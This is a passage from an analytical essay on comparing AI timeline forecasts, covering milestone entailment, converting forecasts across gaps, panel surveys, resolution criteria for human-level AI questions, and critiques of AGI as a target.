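*P*(A by *t*) ≤ *P*(B by *t*)

A forecaster who breaks this rule has made a mistake, whatever she believes about AI. The rule also lets a reader put bounds on forecasts that nobody has published. In November, Lifland and colleagues each gave TED-AI a chance of between 35% and 65% before 2028. An AI that matches the best experts at nearly all cognitive tasks can almost certainly do AI research, so whoever said 65% should give a superhuman AI researcher at least about 65% by the same date. Zvi gives that milestone less than 50% in 2027. His chance for TED-AI must therefore also be below about 50%, at least 15 points lower than that of the most confident member of the group. Some of that difference may come from the group's assumption that nobody deliberately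 slows AI, which Zvi may not share, but it cannot come from one target being harder than the other.

It also looks odd that the forecasts put HLMI before the LEAP panel's AGI. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including the good ones, would meet the panel's standards for desk work and cost. The AI researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, which implies at least a 50% chance of that level of desk work by then. A forecaster with the LEAP panel's median views would give AGI only about a 25% chance by 2042 (an 80% chance that it happens before 2100, multiplied by about a 32% chance that it happens by 2042 if it does).

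The panel gives its AGI half the probability that the AI researchers give HLMI, even though AGI requires less ability. Part of the reason may be that AGI has to be a single product on the market and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. The panel's experts may also be more cautious than the AI researchers. The timing of the surveys doesn't help explain the difference, because the panel answered 16 months later, when AI was more advanced.

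The rule fails if B has a requirement that A lacks. For example, HLMI does not imply the strong Metaculus target, because a collection of specialised machines could achieve HLMI even if no "unified system" existed.

Conditional medians can also appear to break the rule when they don't. Suppose a forecaster is certain that B will happen this century, and her median is 2060. She gives A, which requires B, only a 20% chance this century, because she thinks it will come from an early burst of progress or not at all. If half of that 20% falls before 2040, her median for A, conditional on A happening this century, is 2040, twenty years before her median for B. Her views are consistent because the median for A covers only the cases where A happens this century, while the median for B covers every case.

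### Conversion: adding the gap

Entailment shows which of two dates should be later but not by how much. To convert a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for a later one, a forecaster has to add the gap between them, which is also uncertain.

Adding the two medians can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the time to the first milestone and the gap after it are each equally likely to be one, two or ten years. Both medians are two years, so they add up to four. If the two times are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years. The median is 11. The sum of the medians is too low because a long delay at either stage is enough to make the total long.

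The medians would add up if slow progress towards the first milestone always meant a long gap after it. The total would then be 2, 4 or 20 years, with a median of 4. Anyone converting between forecasts therefore has to specify whether the two delays are related.

Real forecasts of the automated coder have the same long right tail. The AI Futures Project attributes it partly to an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and human labour. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A lognormal curve, which has a long right tail, puts his median in late 2028 when fitted to those two points.

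TED-AI is a broader version of human level, and Halstead's forecast can be converted into a date for it under two assumptions about the gap. The short gap is equally likely to last six months, one year or two years. The long gap is equally likely to last five, ten or twenty years. Neither is anyone's published forecast, and both assume that the gap doesn't depend on when the automated coder arrives. If *F* is the forecast for the automated coder and *g₁*, *g₂* and *g₃* are the possible gaps, the chance of TED-AI by time *t* is:

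(*F*(*t* − *g₁*) + *F*(*t* − *g₂*) + *F*(*t* − *g₃*)) / 3

| | Automated coder | TED-AI after a short gap | TED-AI after a long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by January 2030 | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| Chance by January 2035 | 80% | 77% | 20% |
| Chance by January 2040 | 87% | 86% | 47% |
| Median | Late 2028 | Early 2030 | Early 2041 |

With a long gap, TED-AI can arrive by January 2035 only if the automated coder arrives by January 2030 and the gap is five years. The probability of both is a third of 60%, or 20%.

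Changing the gap moves the median by eleven years, even though the forecast for the automated coder stays the same. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians for the automated coder were two years apart, so for anyone who mainly cares about TED-AI, the gap may matter much more than their disagreement about coding. Adding the medians would have given late 2029 for the short gap, which is a few months too early, and late 2038 for the long one, which is more than two years too early.

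Halstead made a more careful conversion. He took the gaps in the group's simulations and capped each one at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. Like Lifland's adjustment, the caps were a rough allowance for automated chip design and production. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months, in case real research has delays that the model misses. Finally, he reweighted the simulations to match his own forecast for the automated coder. Because he kept each gap with the automated coder date from the same simulation, his method preserves any link between a late automated coder and a long gap.

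Half of Halstead's simulations had a maximum gap of five years or less, so he considers the long gap here unlikely. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives some reason to take it more seriously. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that data from OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on the untidy work inside those companies. If he is right, AI could take over coding, where much of the work is easy to check, many years before it matches experts in management or law. But an automated coder would also have to handle a company's untidy software work, so part of the delay Naam describes would come before coding is automated rather than after.

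### Asking the same people about several targets

Entailment and conversion both require assumptions about how targets are related. Asking the same forecasters about more than one target can show how they relate the targets. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in spring 2026, when its panel gave dates for both AGI and AI that can usually complete eight-hour software tasks.

| | Eight-hour software tasks | AGI, if before 2100 | Difference |
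|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 | 19 years |
| Difference | 2 years | 3 years | |

The full table shows that, of the 22 years between the superforecasters' 2028 and the experts' 2050, 19 or 20 come from the difference in target and only two or three from the difference between the groups. Comparing those two dates alone would therefore overstate how much the groups disagree.

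However, group medians hide disagreement between individuals. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize each, so the target is fairly clear. The median expert said 60%, but according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more and another quarter gave about 30% or less. Different definitions of AGI can't have caused that spread, because the question didn't depend on one.

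Individual forecasters also can't always be ranked by optimism. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update expected the automated coder slightly sooner than Lifland did, but expected TED-AI later. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years can't convert Lifland's forecasts into the commenter's, because they disagree about the time between the two milestones as well as the date of the first.

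Researchers can also ask about the gap directly. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow from several scenarios for the automation of AI research. This kind of question separates people who doubt that AI will automate research from people who think it will but expect little to change. Eighteen people are too few to represent any profession, but a larger panel could use the same design.

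When researchers ask one person about several targets, her first answer may influence the next. This may have affected respondents who gave dates for four occupations before giving one for FAOL. Researchers can randomize the question order and compare the results. They can also point out answers that break the entailment rule and let people correct them.

Even when two forecasts have the same target, the number of years between their medians is an imperfect measure of disagreement. A reader of the August update noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for TED-AI were not getting closer, and suggested comparing the ratio of the times remaining until each date. Lifland replied that forecasts of one day and ten days would have a large ratio but almost the same practical implications. He also thought a one-year difference matters more when both dates are near, so the best measure would be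 somewhere between the difference in years and the ratio.

### What a comparable forecast should specify

Choosing the event comes before writing the rules. A good target matters to some decision and arrives early enough for people to act on it. HLMI comes too late, since most important decisions about AI will have been made by the time machines do every task more cheaply than people. The date of transformative AI is ambiguous because it depends on the rest of the world as well as on the technology. Suppose the AI of 2028 could transform the economy within ten years without improving further, and the AI of 2030 could do it in one. If the transformation comes in 2031, 2028 and 2030 both have some claim to be the year transformative AI arrived. For many plans, the order and spacing of several earlier milestones will be more useful than the date of a final one.

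Writing good resolution rules is difficult even for events only weeks away. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. The researchers used AI agents to write 1,499 questions due to resolve by the end of 2025, and an expert who checked 100 of them found three that needed annulling. All three failed for lack of data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection in one case, and the permitted sources had never published the figures in the other two. A question about human-level AI may need its sources to keep publishing for decades.

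Other common faults include vague terms, situations the rules don't cover, and events that meet the wording but miss its purpose. An irrelevant obstacle can also decide the outcome, as *Montezuma's Revenge* may do for the weak Metaculus question. If a question sets an extreme threshold, such as AI doing 100% of jobs, its date may depend on one unusual occupation that nobody has bothered to automate. The possible answers can also be incomplete. Bouchard pointed out that the LEAP panel's three scenarios for 2030 had no "none of these" option.

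A forecast that avoids these faults and allows comparison with others should state:

1. the human standard, including its year, because people who work with AI may improve
2. which tasks count, who selects them and what share AI must pass
3. what counts as the system, what it may cost and what help it may have
4. whether it has to learn from experience, how quickly, and how much it may forget
5. whether the date is for the system's existence, its sale or its widespread use
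6. who judges, on what evidence, and what happens if that evidence is missing
7. what the forecaster assumes about wars, catastrophes and deliberate slowdowns
8. the probability for several fixed dates and for "never", and whether it is the forecaster's own impression or also takes account of other people's views.

Anyone who repeats a forecast should quote its definition in full. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, describe AI Impacts' HLMI as the ability to do "most human professions", but that wording comes from Müller and Bostrom.

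Here is a question about human-level AI that follows the list:

> What is the probability that an AI system will pass this test by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2060, and that none ever will? During 2027, an independent organiser selects 50 mainly non-physical occupations at random, giving more weight to those that account for more of US wages. It selects ten tasks per occupation, each of which takes a professional between an hour and a week. Professionals do the tasks without AI, and the organiser keeps the tasks and the results secret. Every year it gives the tasks to the leading AI systems, including unreleased ones that developers submit. Experts compare the work without knowing who or what produced it. A system passes if its work is at least as good as the median professional's on 90% of all tasks and on at least half of the tasks in every occupation. The system must cost no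 more than the professional and have no human help, but may use any software submitted with it. If the organiser can't run the test, three experts it named in 2027 decide by majority whether any existing system would pass. Forecasters answer twice, once for the world as they expect it to be and once assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The question leaves out learning over months, which needs a test of its own:

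> What is the probability that an AI system will pass this test by the end of each of the same years, and that none ever will? An independent organiser places copies of the system in 30 offices across ten white-collar occupations. Each copy starts alongside a new employee with the usual qualifications, and both get the same training and feedback. After six months, both do new tasks that depend on knowing the office's clients, habits and past mistakes. A fresh copy of the system, given only the documents a new employee receives on the first day, does the same tasks. The system passes if, in at least half of the offices, it does as well as the new employee and its lead over the fresh copy is at least as large as the employee's improvement since the first week. Its scores on a general test may fall by no more than two percentage points over the six months. It may store lessons in its weights,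 notes or tools, but its developer may not replace it, adjust it by hand or share lessons between offices. The organiser repeats the test every year. If the organiser can't do this, the same three-expert vote resolves the question. Give answers with and without a deliberate slowdown, as before.

The fresh copy is necessary because a very capable system might do well in any office without having learned anything there. The ban on sharing lessons is more debatable. In an interview quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, Patel imagined copies of a model learning every job in the economy and combining what they learned. An employer would value that even if no single copy learned as quickly as a person. Asking the same forecasters a second version of the question that allows sharing would show how much the ban affects their dates.

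Both tests would be expensive, and the second could not produce a result until at least six months after a suitable system existed. Passing the first test would not prove that AI could replace the professionals, because that test includes no task longer than a week.

### Whether to drop AGI as a target

Better forecasting questions are of little use if no threshold matters. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company's claim to have built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, in which an explosion proved that the atomic bomb worked and its use soon helped to end a war. They don't expect AGI to be obvious when it arrives, and they expect it to change the world slowly because companies need decades to develop products, retrain staff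 and reorganise around a new technology.

They divide definitions of AGI into those based on a system's effects, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests, and find a serious fault in each group. A system's effects depend on what society allows. For instance, AI could not fully replace a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on human patients, which they should not do. Inner workings are hard to observe. If the definition is a set of tests, developers can train their systems to pass the tests without making the systems useful.

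This is a strong argument against treating AGI as a single event, and the range of dates in the table of targets supports it. Their criticism of tests also applies to the first model question, since success on 500 sample tasks may not carry over to a real workplace. The second question partly avoids this problem by using real offices, but it can't show how quickly other offices would adopt the system.

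The argument is weaker against narrower milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they want early warning systems for it. Such a system needs a threshold and a plan made in advance for what to do when AI crosses it. Their belief that economic change will take decades is also a forecast, and testing it requires dated predictions about adoption, wages or productivity.

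Planners also have to act before the disagreement is resolved. Sarma and colleagues report that, in exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Zvi warns equally against plans that work only if the crucial events come in 2027 and plans that work only if they come later. A government can prepare for either timeline by deciding now which observable events would make it change course.

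Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing which event to forecast based on the decision at hand. Security measures should respond to dangerous capabilities, which can matter before a product is on sale, while policies for workers can wait for measurable changes in employment and productivity. They propose two events that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away: AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. The second still needs the kind of specification set out above, because AI could reach half of the tasks, half of the working hours and half of the important ideas years apart.
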